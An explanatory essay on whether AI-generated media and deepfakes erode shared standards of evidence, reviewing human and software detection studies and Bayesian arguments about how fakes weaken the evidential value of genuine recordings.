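# Synthetic media and shared reality: how convincing fakes affect public trust, and whether they could do more harm than social media did

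## The claim that synthetic media could break shared reality

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that an AI system has generated or substantially altered. They include film effects and translated speeches as well as forged evidence. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. A synthetic person is an AI-generated persona that somebody passes off as human, such as a fake account, influencer, expert or caller. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called these "counterfeit people". Authentic media are recordings and reports that are what they purport to be.

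Since about 2018, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have warned that convincing fakes could damage shared reality, meaning the facts most members of a society accept and the standards of evidence they use to settle disputes. The standards matter more than the facts, because a society can tolerate disagreement about what happened as long as its members agree that a bank record, a court's finding or an unedited recording would settle it.

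The word "deepfake" has no settled meaning. AlgoSoc's *Not Just Fake News* (2026), an essay from a Dutch research programme, traces it to a Reddit user in 2017 and collects rival definitions. Merriam-Webster's requires that the recording misrepresent someone. The European Union's AI Act also covers objects, places and events, while the American TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only intimate images of identifiable people. A forged photograph of an explosion with nobody in it is therefore a deepfake under the AI Act but not under Merriam-Webster's definition, and a count of deepfakes means little unless readers know which definition was used.

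### Three different kinds of damage

Suppose a video circulates of a mayor taking an envelope of cash. If the video is forged and a voter believes it, the voter now holds a false belief. If it is genuine but the voter dismisses it because they have seen too many forgeries, the harm is a loss of trust in true material. If the mayor's supporters and opponents see the same clip, forensic report and newspaper investigation but cannot agree that any of them counts as evidence, they have lost their common standards for settling disputes.

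Writers often conflate belief in fakes, distrust of authentic footage and the loss of common standards, but one can rise while another falls. A voter who doubts every video will rarely believe a forged one, but will also dismiss real footage of a bribe. The first two are easier to measure. A researcher can show people forged clips to see whether they believe them, and authentic clips to see whether trust has dropped. Common standards belong to a whole society, so individual questionnaires capture them poorly.

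### How the worry developed

The current debate goes back to *Deep Fakes*, an article by two American law professors, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron. They posted a draft in July 2018, and the *California Law Review* published it in 2019. The article opens with the case of Emma González, a survivor of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. A magazine video showed González tearing up a shooting target. Someone altered the picture so that the sheet became the US Constitution, and the forgery went viral and fooled many people. Chesney and Citron thought the harm stayed limited because the genuine picture was already in wide circulation, journalists were watching the gun-control debate closely, and the forgery was poor. Better software removes only the last of those protections, but the first is also missing when only one phone recorded an event, since there is no well-known original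 to check against.

Much of the article is about social media, which Chesney and Citron saw as the means by which fakes spread. Easy forgery alarmed them because almost anyone could now reach a mass audience, and people were passing on whatever others seemed to believe, especially if it was novel or negative. The two lawyers concluded that democratic debate works best when it starts from shared facts, and that deepfakes would let people "live in their own subjective realities", each with manufactured evidence to match. Later writers took up this conclusion. Chesney and Citron also coined the term "liar's dividend" for what a person gains by dismissing a true recording as fake. Most of the harms to society they listed were hypothetical, such as fakes showing a police shooting or an emergency official announcing a missile strike on Los Angeles.

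Philosophers, including Regina Rini and Don Fallis, then asked what recordings contribute to knowledge. Meanwhile, the predicted catastrophe did not visibly arrive. In October 2025, just after OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI videos, Michigan Public (2025) quoted the researcher Solomon Messing: "society hasn't really decayed because of deepfakes". Messing said few of the early fakes had gained much traction. By contrast, Sam Gregory of the human-rights group WITNESS argued in *Sora is here. The window to save visual truth is closing* that hyper-realistic video was spreading before companies had committed to safeguards, and that visual evidence was close to becoming unreliable. In a later Michigan Public report, a former OpenAI engineer thought visual evidence was already unreliable but defended the release, arguing that someone else would have done it.

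Messing's observation is a fair test of the 2018 scenarios. It is weaker evidence about Sora, which gave much better tools to many more people, and it would not reveal a loss of trust that happened gradually rather than in one dramatic event.

### Ferrara's four layers and the "Generative AI Paradox"

Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, has given the fullest account of how synthetic media could gradually break shared reality. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) argues that the main danger has shifted from single forgeries to a "synthetic reality", in which fabricated evidence, people and conversations support one another, so that someone inside it has little to test it against.

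Ferrara builds this setting from four layers: content, identity, interaction and institutions. One of the paper's cases shows how they combine. In early 2024 an employee in Hong Kong joined what looked like a confidential video meeting with senior colleagues, then transferred large sums to several accounts. Fraudsters had assembled the meeting from public video and voice recordings. The synthetic pictures and voices were the content, and because they depicted particular colleagues, they also supplied the identity. The interaction came from the fraudsters giving instructions and approvals as a real manager would. Newer systems can automate this part too, probing a target's doubts and adjusting the argument. The institution was the company, whose controls in effect treated a familiar face as authorisation.

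Ferrara argues that courts, banks, newsrooms and election offices share several assumptions because they designed their procedures when certain proofs were hard to fake. They assume that a recognised voice identifies the speaker, that official-looking paperwork is hard to obtain, that a human has time to review anything important, and that a correction will reach the people who saw the error. The last assumption is the most relevant to shared reality. If a campaign can write a different falsehood for every small group of voters, a public rebuttal mostly reaches people who never saw the claim and misses many who did.

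A recording used to be persuasive partly because faking one took skill and money. Once faking is cheap, a clip of a mayor taking an envelope of cash could exist whether or not it happened, so a careful viewer gives it less weight. The paradox is that this is rational for each viewer, but if everyone does it, Ferrara writes, societies may end up "discounting digital evidence altogether", true recordings included. Establishing any fact then costs more. Ferrara calls the extra cost an "epistemic tax", which only people with lawyers and forensic experts can pay.

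Ferrara makes four testable predictions: more reliance on authenticated channels, slower and patchier corrections, more verification work inside institutions, and more public figures claiming that real evidence is fake. The prediction about authenticated channels doesn't fit well with the word "altogether". If people learn to ignore unauthenticated clips and rely on sources that can vouch for their footage, they have changed their standards of evidence but may still have those standards in common. Whether they would all pick the same sources is probably the more important question.

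The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not measure any of this. Ferrara chose the cases to illustrate different mechanisms and calls them illustrative lower bounds on the true number. The paper also proposes measures of what Ferrara calls epistemic security, such as the share of widely seen media with a verifiable origin or the time a community takes to agree on whether an item is authentic, but it reports no values for them.

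### Who expects more harm than social media did

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, an American group that campaigns against manipulative design. In their March 2023 talk *The AI Dilemma*, they called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI and said that humanity lost. That AI only chose which human-made posts to show. Its makers wanted to maximise engagement, and Harris and Raskin argued that this small mismatch with the public interest was enough to cause addiction, polarisation, fake news and a breakdown in democracy. They described generative AI, which creates material as well as selecting it, as the second contact.

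Harris and Raskin also gave more specific reasons. Software could already copy a voice from three seconds of audio, so no institution that relies on how a person looks or sounds could be sure whom it was dealing with. Companies that had competed for attention would now compete for intimacy, through chatbots that people treat as friends. Society could not easily back out, because news, elections and teenage social life had come to depend on social media before anyone regulated it, and the same would happen with AI. Harris and Raskin predicted that "all content-based verification" would break in 2023, but Ferrara, writing three years later, still describes courts, newsrooms and banks as relying on such evidence, though under growing strain. They also said that 2024 would bring the last human election. People would still run in later elections, but whoever had more computing power would win.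 They were referring to the 2028 presidential race, so this forecast has not yet been tested.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari joined them that same month in a newspaper essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). They argue that laws, money, religions and nations all depend on language, so a machine that has mastered language can affect all of them. They also argue that if "very primitive" AI could draw a "curtain of illusions" over society by sorting posts, a system that writes the posts can do worse. Harari's own version of the argument focuses on fake people. In remarks that Fortune (2023) reported, Harari compared them to fake money and said that trust collapses when nobody can tell who is real, and that free societies need that trust more than dictatorships do.

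In an October 2024 conversation published by the Center for Humane Technology, Harari gave humanity an F for its handling of social media. He blamed the technology on the grounds that political conversation has broken down in the United States, Israel, France and Brazil alike, so no one country's circumstances can explain it. This is suggestive at best, because democracies have much in common besides social media, and something else they share could explain the breakdown.

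Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, make a more specific claim in *AI Is About to Make Social Media (Much) More Toxic* (2023). They expect AI to make social media itself "far more destructive", rather than comparing the harms of the two, and they predict that this will happen in four ways. First, floods of fakes will leave the public hesitant to trust anything, even if people quickly see through each one, and realistic video will still feel true after viewers learn that it is false. Second, AI influencers will tailor themselves to each user, like a casino that builds a new slot machine for every customer. Third, children will find the result harder to stop using because they have less self-control. Fourth, authoritarian governments will manipulate their own people and foreign ones more skilfully.

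Haidt and Schmidt asked readers to imagine all of social media's harms intensifying within 18 months, in time for the 2024 presidential election. Haidt still argued in a 2025 interview, quoted in Mattingly's *Expert Warns of Next Online Danger Coming for Kids*, that AI would take social media's pathways of harm "and multiply them".

Some versions of the claim don't depend on fakes. In Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*, the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu worry about personal AI assistants that rewrite information to suit each user. Two fans of the same football team would no longer read the same article about it. They think we may come to miss today's echo chambers, which people at least share with others.

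More recent statements repeat the comparison but add little support for it. Tristan Harris said again on the podcast Making Sense in April 2026 that the simple AI behind social media had been enough to break down shared reality. In September, Landymore (2026) reported in *Former Google Exec Warns That AI Could Be Causing Terrible Harm* that a former Google safety executive had warned that AI might harm minors more than social media had. That warning concerns children rather than public evidence, and proving that AI is worse than social media for one would not prove that it is worse for the other.

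Most of these writers argue that because the weak AI in social media did great damage, a stronger one will do more. This assumes that social media did the damage, which researchers dispute for both polarisation and mental health. It also assumes that the harm grows with the power to create content, which is not obvious. If people were hurt by the ranking of posts and the hours they spent on them, better fakes would have to compete for the same hours, and might displace human-made rubbish without adding to the total.

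### A yardstick for the comparison

A fair comparison of synthetic media and social media requires knowing, for each, how many people it reaches, how much it affects each person, how long the effect lasts, whether the effect can be reversed, and how strong the evidence is that the technology caused it.

Public harm depends on both reach and effect per person. A deepfake that fools nearly everyone who sees it does little public damage if few people see it, while a platform that billions of people use can do a good deal of damage even if it affects each person only slightly. Duration also matters, since a belief may fade in a week while a habit of distrust can last for years. Harris and Raskin's point about dependence concerns reversibility. A newspaper can correct a false story, but no one can restore a lost habit of trusting recordings by publishing a correction.

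Haidt and Schmidt cite a review which found that most reported associations between digital media use and trust looked bad for democracy. This could be because social media makes people distrustful, or because distrustful people spend more time on it. Experiments that randomly assign people to use or leave a platform can distinguish between these explanations, though usually only over weeks. Many fakes reach their audience through social platforms, which makes it harder to separate the effects of synthetic media from those of social media. Attributing a harm to synthetic media requires asking whether the same platform would have caused it anyway with human-made material.

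Researchers often state the size of an effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores are spread, so that they can compare studies that use different scales. Suppose a survey scores trust in the news from 0 to 100, with an average of 50 and an SD of 20. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall between 30 and 70. If an effect of 0.1 SD lowered everyone's trust equally, each score would fall by 2 points, too little to notice in a friend. But if a score below 30 counts as deep distrust, the share of people in that group would rise from 15.9 to 18.4 per cent, which is 2.5 million more people in a country of 100 million adults. Effects of the same size in SDs are not necessarily equally harmful, so a drop of 0.1 SD in trust could be better or worse than a rise of 0.1 SD in depression.

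The argument that convincing fakes will break shared reality, and do more harm than social media did, depends on a series of separate claims. Some build on the ones before them, while others add damage by a route of their own:

1. People and software cannot reliably tell synthetic media from authentic media.
2. A recording therefore gives weaker evidence that an event took place.
3. Convincing fakes lead more people into false beliefs than older kinds of deception did.
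4. People whom genuine recordings incriminate escape blame by calling them fake.
5. The public comes to trust authentic news and footage less.
6. Synthetic people give the public a false picture of what other citizens think.
7. Opposing groups stop accepting any common way to settle a dispute, and the resulting harm exceeds what social media did.

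## How well people and software can tell synthetic from real

The first claim in that series is the easiest to test. A researcher mixes genuine clips with fakes and asks viewers to call each one real or fake. The researcher then measures the share of fakes that viewers catch and the share of genuine clips that they wrongly call fake. A single accuracy figure shows neither. Someone who answers "real" every time, without watching the clips, scores 50 per cent if half the clips are fake and 90 per cent if one in ten is.

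Software can make the opposite mistake and flag real videos as fake. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, ran a detector called FaceForensics on 70 short videos, half of them deepfakes. It flagged 83 per cent of the fakes but also 86 per cent of the real videos, for an overall accuracy of 49 per cent.

Psychologists therefore separate discernment, the ability to tell real items from fake ones, from response bias, a tendency to answer "real" or "fake" whatever the item is. They usually measure discernment with a score called d′ ("d-prime"):

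d′ = z(share of fakes called fake) − z(share of genuine items called fake)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means the viewer is as likely to call a genuine item fake as to call a fake item fake. Suppose a viewer catches 69 per cent of fakes and wrongly rejects 31 per cent of genuine clips, then reads an alarming article and starts catching 84 per cent of fakes but rejecting 50 per cent of genuine clips. Their d′ is about 1 both times, so they have become more suspicious but no better at telling fakes from genuine clips.

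### Viewers against the newest video generators

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested the kind of clip a political forger would want, in which one person speaks to a camera, at a podium or in a studio. They had Google's Gemini model describe each of 271 real clips from four frames. They gave the descriptions to seven recent video generators, and with the three open-source ones they also made versions that started from the real clip's first frame. This produced 2,420 synthetic clips that closely matched the real ones in setting and framing. Every clip lasted five seconds.

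About 118 student volunteers, mostly from technical universities, judged a sample of the clips without sound. They caught 52.6 per cent of the fakes and recognised 76.0 per cent of the real clips. In the same sessions they caught 74.5 and 69.8 per cent of the fakes from two other collections, which consist largely of swapped or animated faces. They recognised real clips from all three collections about equally well, so the new fakes were harder to spot, and viewers were not just more inclined to call clips real.

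These viewers told fake from real better than the paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", suggests. They called 52.6 per cent of the fake clips fake, but only 24 per cent of the genuine ones, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.8. The paper's text describes 52.6 per cent as barely above chance, but the fairer baseline is about 24 per cent, because that is presumably how often these viewers would have called a flawless forgery fake.

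Viewers caught 76.5 per cent of the synthetic clips from Grok Imagine and 47.5 per cent of those from Google's Veo 3.1, but only 25.2 per cent of those that LTX 2.3, an open-source model, made from a first frame. Shykula and colleagues point out that that rate is about what one would expect if people could see no difference. LTX 2.3 takes about three minutes to make a clip on one data-centre processor.

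Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people silent clips of films, historical scenes and nature. The viewers recognised 64 per cent of the real footage. They caught 79 per cent of the clips that software had animated from a still image, but only 43 per cent of those it had made from a text description. In DF26, by contrast, clips made from an image were generally harder to spot. The choice of model probably matters more than the method. *Synthetic Realities* used Veo 3 for text and an earlier LTX model for images. Viewers caught 79 per cent of the clips from that earlier model and about 25 per cent of those from LTX 2.3, although the comparison is rough because the scenes and viewers differed.

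People were bad at telling synthetic media from real media before the current generators existed. Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers in 2024 and found human accuracy near chance, according to a summary by Shykula and colleagues. In a 2020 experiment described by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, viewers caught 71 per cent of easy deepfakes but only 25 per cent of very difficult ones. People are still about as bad at detecting the hardest fakes, but anyone with the right software can now make one from a single picture.

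### What a viewer's verdict is worth

The two rates also determine how much weight a viewer's opinion deserves. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. In the DF26 test, viewers called 76 per cent of real clips and 47.4 per cent of fakes "real", so that verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.76/0.474, or about 1.6. They called 52.6 per cent of fakes and 24 per cent of real clips "fake", which gives a ratio of 0.526/0.24, or about 2.2.

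If a clip is equally likely to be real or fake, the probability that it is real rises to 62 per cent when a viewer calls it real, and the probability that it is fake rises to 69 per cent when a viewer calls it fake. Either judgment is better than a guess, but few people would consider it enough evidence for a serious accusation. For the LTX clips made from a first frame, a judgment of "fake" raises the probability that the clip is fake only from 50 to 51 per cent.

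If two viewers judged independently, two verdicts of "fake" would raise the probability that a clip is fake to 83 per cent. But viewers of the same clip tend to miss the same flaws, so a second opinion helps less than that. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, ten paid online workers judged each of 96 videos. Pooling their answers made the verdicts more stable but did not identify the fakes that most of the workers had missed.

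### Faces, voices and live calls

Studies of still images of faces show that newer fakes are not always harder to detect. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues had 2,203 students rate photographs of real people and faces from StyleGAN2, an older image generator. The average student's ratings would have ranked a real and a fake face in the right order only 53 per cent of the time. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) used faces from Adobe Firefly, a newer type of generator. Their 172 volunteers classified 65.5 per cent of faces correctly, though studying labelled examples first may have helped them.

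The same volunteers did much worse with voices, classifying only 54.0 per cent of recordings correctly when half were clones, meaning synthetic copies of a particular person's voice. Their d′ was 0.20 for voices, compared with 0.85 for faces. Skill with faces barely predicted skill with voices, and confidence predicted accuracy only for faces. Stock AI voices, which don't imitate a particular person, are easier to detect. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, a 2025 study, reports a d′ of 1.30 for them.

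A fraudster posing as someone's daughter needs a voice that sounds like her as well as human. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person. Listeners said yes to 59 per cent of pairs that matched a clone with its real speaker, 69 per cent of pairs of genuine recordings of one speaker, and 26 per cent of pairs from two different people. The clones came fairly close to genuine recordings, partly because listeners are poor at matching real voices too. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that clones passed as the real speaker more often, about 80 per cent of the time. A parent might do better, because most of Tang and Groh's listeners could not name the speaker, and people make fewer of these errors with voices they know.

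Voice clones are easier to spot beside the original, but few people who answer a suspicious call have a genuine recording to compare. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports a test in which listeners heard a real recording and a clone and had to pick the real one. They mistook the best clone for the real recording in 35.6 per cent of rounds, compared with the 50 per cent expected for a perfect clone. Listeners noticed that clones lacked the background sounds and changes of pace in natural speech.

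*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 listeners on recordings that imitated the opening of scam calls. They were right only 37.5 per cent of the time, and most of them mistook five of the eight human recordings for AI. They relied on pauses and filler words, which the researchers had written into the scripts for both the human and synthetic voices. The study is tiny, and the two people who recorded the human voices may well have sounded artificial when reading a scripted "um".

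Keeping up a conversation still seems harder for software than producing a convincing clip. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a test of recorded spoken dialogues in which no AI system passed as human even half the time. Participants accepted 87 per cent of genuine English dialogues as human, but only 70 per cent of genuine Chinese ones.

One possible defence on a live video call, as in the Hong Kong fraud, is to ask the caller to turn their head or cover part of their face, since software that swaps faces in real time may draw these movements badly. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) describes 108 live sessions in which six people impersonated 24 others. Some gestures helped detection software, and others made little or no difference. The trial was small and tested only software, so it doesn't show whether a colleague on the call would notice anything.

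### Detection software

Besides the student volunteers, Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors from recent academic papers. They scored each detector by how often it would rank a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip, so guessing would score 50 per cent. On one of the older collections, the nine scored between 76 and 94 per cent. On DF26 they scored between 44 and 70 per cent, and two fell below 50, meaning they tended to rank real clips as more suspicious than fakes.

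All nine detectors had been trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, which helps to explain the collapse. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) explains that detectors often look for traces left when someone alters a genuine recording, such as a mismatch between a changed soundtrack and an unaltered picture. A video generated entirely by software has no unaltered part to create such a mismatch.

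Newer training data helped, but unevenly. Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on clips from one generator, HunyuanVideo, and its average score on the remaining clips rose from 76.0 to 82.3 per cent. Its score on Veo 3.1 rose from 76.6 to 95.6, although it had not been trained on any Veo clips. But its score on LTX clips made from a first frame fell from 86.5 to 67.0, and training on LTX clips instead lowered the average. A detector that a company retrains often might do much better than these nine, but the company would still have to guess which generator a forger will use next.

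People and software also miss different fakes. Viewers could not distinguish the LTX clips from real footage, but those clips were among the easier ones for three of the original detectors, which scored between 79 and 84 per cent on them. The gap was wider with StyleGAN2 faces. One program that Pehlivanoglu and colleagues tested correctly classified 97 per cent of both real and fake faces, while the students were close to guessing. Software can be excellent at detecting the kinds of fakes it was trained on, but a newsroom can't be sure that an unfamiliar clip is one of those kinds.

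### Confidence and the urge to share

In November 2025, 71 per cent of 1,000 American adults surveyed were at least somewhat confident that they could recognise AI video, according to Verasight's *AI-generated video detection inspires confidence in seven-in-ten Americans*.

That same month, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, tested 973 American adults on silent clips of everyday scenes, such as cats playing or people cooking. Participants correctly classified 61.5 per cent of the AI clips and 63.5 per cent of the human-made ones, with no overall lean towards either answer. Before starting, they had predicted their scores, and their predictions averaged 62 per cent. This was almost exactly right, but only because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. The weakest quarter expected 59 per cent and got 45, while the strongest quarter expected 64 and got 82.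 The weakest quarter also placed themselves at about the 59th percentile, when they were at the 13th.

Xue and colleagues also asked how likely people were to share each clip with family or friends. The more people's certainty exceeded their accuracy, the more willing they were to share. Each standard deviation of excess certainty went with an increase of about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. At the level of individual clips, this link held only for clips that viewers judged to be human-made, while more excess certainty went with less willingness to share clips they took for AI.

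If overconfidence does make people share, the fakes that fool viewers most completely would also spread furthest. The study can't establish that overconfidence has this effect, because people gave all three answers about a clip together, and some of the pattern could come from people who favour the high end of every scale. People also only said whether they would share a clip, and they might act differently in practice.

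### Genuine clips that people call fake

The genuine items that people reject matter at least as much for shared reality as the fakes they miss, though researchers and headline writers tend to concentrate on the missed fakes. How often people reject genuine items varies a great deal. The most accurate viewers below come from *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), whose results are more encouraging than its title suggests. The last column applies the earlier calculation to each test, again starting from even odds.

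| Test | Fakes caught | Genuine items called fake | Chance that an item called fake is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?*, videos | 73.3% | 11.8% | 86% |
| Shykula and colleagues, silent clips of speakers | 52.6% | 24.0% | 69% |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, older deepfake videos | 50% | 25% | 67% |
| Ivory and colleagues, faces | 57.3% | 26.4% | 68% |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, older synthetic faces | 31% | 33% | 48% |
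| Sarfraz and colleagues, films, history and nature | 57% | 36% | 61% |
| Xue and colleagues, everyday scenes | 61.5% | 36.5% | 63% |
| Ivory and colleagues, voices | 51.4% | 43.5% | 54% |

The subject of a clip can matter as much as its quality. Sarfraz and colleagues found that viewers mistook just over half of the real nature footage for AI. Viewers seem to have been suspicious mainly of scenery. The paper describes a general bias towards assuming that clips are synthetic, but its averages imply that viewers answered "AI" slightly less than half the time. The online workers in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* rarely rejected authentic videos.

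When viewers call a clip fake, they are more likely to be wrong where fakes are rare than in a test where half the clips are fake. Suppose one clip in 20 is fake and viewers perform as they did on DF26. Out of 1,000 clips, they would catch 26 of the 50 fakes but wrongly call 228 of the 950 real ones fake, so about nine out of ten clips they called fake would be real.

Viewers would probably behave somewhat differently in ordinary life, because the tests differ from it in ways that have opposing effects. A silent five-second clip with no source or context lacks the best clues, such as who posted it, whether other outlets have it, and whether the speaker would plausibly say such a thing. But the researchers also tell participants to look for fakes. The DF26 volunteers did not know that half their clips were fake, yet most of them called about half fake. People who expected fewer fakes would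 presumably reject fewer genuine clips and miss more of the fakes.

Being told to look for AI also changes how people watch. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 40 viewers. In one AI clip, a balloon burst while a single stick elsewhere in the picture turned into two. People who were simply watching looked mostly at the balloon, while those looking for AI spent more time on the area around the stick. Ivory and colleagues conclude that people outside the laboratory may accept fakes even more readily than test results suggest. *What I See is What I Hear* cites evidence that warnings can make people reject more authentic clips without catching more fakes, so telling the public to be on guard may not help.

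Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, tested people in conditions closer to ordinary viewing. In three experiments in 2023, they showed people an educational video about viruses and asked only afterwards whether it had been digitally altered. Of those who saw the unaltered version, 10 to 14 per cent said it had been altered, a smaller share than in most of the tests above, but around 40 per cent said they did not know. Across all versions, people who thought the video was altered found it less credible, whether or not they were right. Some of them, though, may have decided it was fake because they disliked what it said.

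## How recordings lose value as evidence

A viewer who cannot tell forged clips from genuine ones has less reason to believe either. Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, made this idea precise in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). He argues that genuine videos become weaker evidence once convincing fakes of the events they show are likely, even if nobody falls for a fake.

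### The information in a video

People don't have time to check everything, so they need some sources they can trust without checking, such as their own eyesight. In *Seeing is not believing*, Fallis calls video "often the next best thing" for distant events. Fallis argues that videos will carry less information once they are easy to fake, as Axios reported in *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019).

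Fallis uses "information" in a technical sense taken from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A signal carries the information that a claim is true if the signal is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022), a reply to Fallis, shows that the amount of information is the likelihood ratio, now applied to the existence of the video rather than to a viewer's opinion of it.

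Fallis illustrates the point with snakes. Coral snakes are venomous and brightly banded, and some king snakes have similar bands but no venom. Where only coral snakes live, the bands are excellent evidence of venom. Where king snakes live too, the bands are weaker evidence, even on a coral snake. Genuine videos lose value as evidence in the same way when forgeries appear. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, adds that the loss depends on the viewer, because a snake expert can still tell the species apart.

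*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* gives an example in which a video of a politician committing a crime has a 0.9 probability of being true before deepfakes and 0.5 afterwards. The odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1, so the likelihood ratio shrinks by a factor of nine, even though the probability falls by a little under half.

### A worked example

The rule that turned viewers' verdicts into probabilities, known as Bayes' rule, works for the video itself too:

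odds after seeing the video = odds before × P(video | event) ÷ P(video | no event)

P(video | event) is the probability that a video surfaces if the event happened. Suppose a voter has heard rumours about the mayor and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the mayor took an envelope of cash at a certain meeting. Let P(video | event) be 0.30, the chance that somebody filmed the mayor taking the money and the video came out. If the mayor did not take it, let f be the probability that somebody forges and releases a video of this particular scene, which is different from the share of all videos that are fake.

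If f is 0.03, the likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.03, or 10. The odds that the mayor took the cash rise from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53 per cent. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 such mayors, 100 took the cash, and 30 of those appear in genuine videos. Of the 900 innocent mayors, 27 appear in fakes. So 30 of the 57 videos a voter might see are genuine.

| Chance of a fake if nothing happened (f) | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the video, starting from 2% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 40% |
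|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 100 | 67% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 10 | 17% | 53% | 87% |
| 0.15 | 2 | 4% | 18% | 57% |

The same genuine video could be behind every row, with only the risk of forgery changing. For the voter who started at 10 per cent, that risk determines whether the clip leaves them nearly certain or barely changes their estimate. Examining the clip closely helps a little. When the student viewers in the DF26 test judged a clip real, their verdict had a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which would raise an estimate of 18 per cent to 26.

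This matters for shared reality because weaker evidence can leave people further apart than if they had never seen it, as the outer columns show. Suppose the mayor's supporters start at 2 per cent and the opponents at 40, a gap of 38 points. A video with a ratio of 100 is strong enough to override those starting views, and both groups end up thinking that the mayor probably took the money. A video with a ratio of 10 convinces the opponents but leaves the supporters at 17 per cent. The two groups are then 70 points apart, although they watched the same clip and nobody made a mistake in reasoning.

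The example leaves out fakes of events that did happen. A forger might fake a video of the mayor taking a bribe without knowing that the mayor really took one. If forgers were as likely to fake a clip when the mayor was guilty and no genuine video had surfaced as when the mayor was innocent, the figures in the 10 per cent column would become 92, 54 and 23. The correction is small unless fakes are common, but it keeps the ratio above 1, so the clip can never be evidence that the mayor is innocent.

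### What makes a fake likely

In *Real Fakes*, the philosopher Harris argues that f does not depend on how many fakes are in circulation. He imagines that a genuine recording of a politician using a slur comes out just before an election. No fake of the scene exists, but the politician's opponents were about to make one and dropped the plan only because the real recording turned up. Anyone who believed the recording could very easily have been watching a forgery, and a count of existing fakes would miss that risk.

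Harris argues that the value of recordings as evidence depends on what *Real Fakes* calls propensity, which is how likely a relevant and convincing fake is to appear, given what people can do, what they want, and how hard others work to remove fakes. If no one wanted to deceive, even perfect video generators would be little cause for worry. The ability to make fakes isn't enough to make recordings useless as evidence. Film studios could fake video long before deepfakes, and anyone can tell a lie, yet people still learn things from footage and from one another.

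If Harris is right, there is no single f for video as a whole, because people have more reason to fake some events than others. Far more people would want to forge a video of a politician using a slur than one of the same politician uttering a platitude. Viewers can be wary of the first kind of video without distrusting all video, just as buyers can be wary of used-car salesmen without distrusting everyone. Pornography made up 96 per cent of the deepfakes that the security firm Deeptrace counted in 2019. Those videos seriously harmed the people they depicted, but they gave viewers little reason to doubt footage of a parliamentary speech. However, people have most reason to fake the recordings that matter most in public life, those of bribes, slurs and atrocities, so these lose value as evidence first. If automated systems start producing fakes regardless of subject, as Harris thinks possible,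 dull footage will lose value too.

Some philosophers describe the loss in terms of knowledge. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* argues that someone who forms a true belief from a genuine video may still not know that it is true, because they could easily have formed the same belief from a deepfake. They are like a driver who happens to look at the one real barn in a district full of painted barn fronts. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* considers a possible solution, which is to ask only how probable a sophisticated fake is. That probability is mainly what a voter or juror needs, and the problem is much less alarming on this approach while such fakes are rare. The paper also examines the difficulties the approach creates for the theory of knowledge.

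### Recordings as a check on what people say

Fallis considers videos one at a time, while Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, considers how recordings affect the reliability of what people say. Most of what anyone knows about public events comes from testimony, meaning other people's word. Rini argues that recordings act as an "epistemic backstop" for testimony because they expose false statements after the fact ("acute correction") and discourage people from making them ("passive regulation").

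Richard Nixon's "smoking gun" tape is the classic example of a recording that disproved a public denial. For months in 1974, Nixon denied any part in the Watergate cover-up, and aides repeated the denials in public. Then he had to hand over a recording from June 1972 in which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. Even his close defenders stopped defending him, and he resigned within weeks. A phone recording had a similar effect in 2018, when a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, of sexual harassment. Fukuda kept denying it after the reporter released the audio, claiming he couldn't tell whose voice it was. The public didn't believe him, and he resigned.

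Passive regulation is harder to see, because the possibility of being recorded deters people from lying in the first place. Rini's example is the quarrel between Donald Trump and James Comey, the FBI director whom Trump fired in 2017. Trump hinted on Twitter that tapes of their conversations might exist, then admitted to having none. Rini argues that the threat backfired. Comey knew about Nixon's tapes and would have had to assume that Trump might have made some too, so the public had a reason to believe him.

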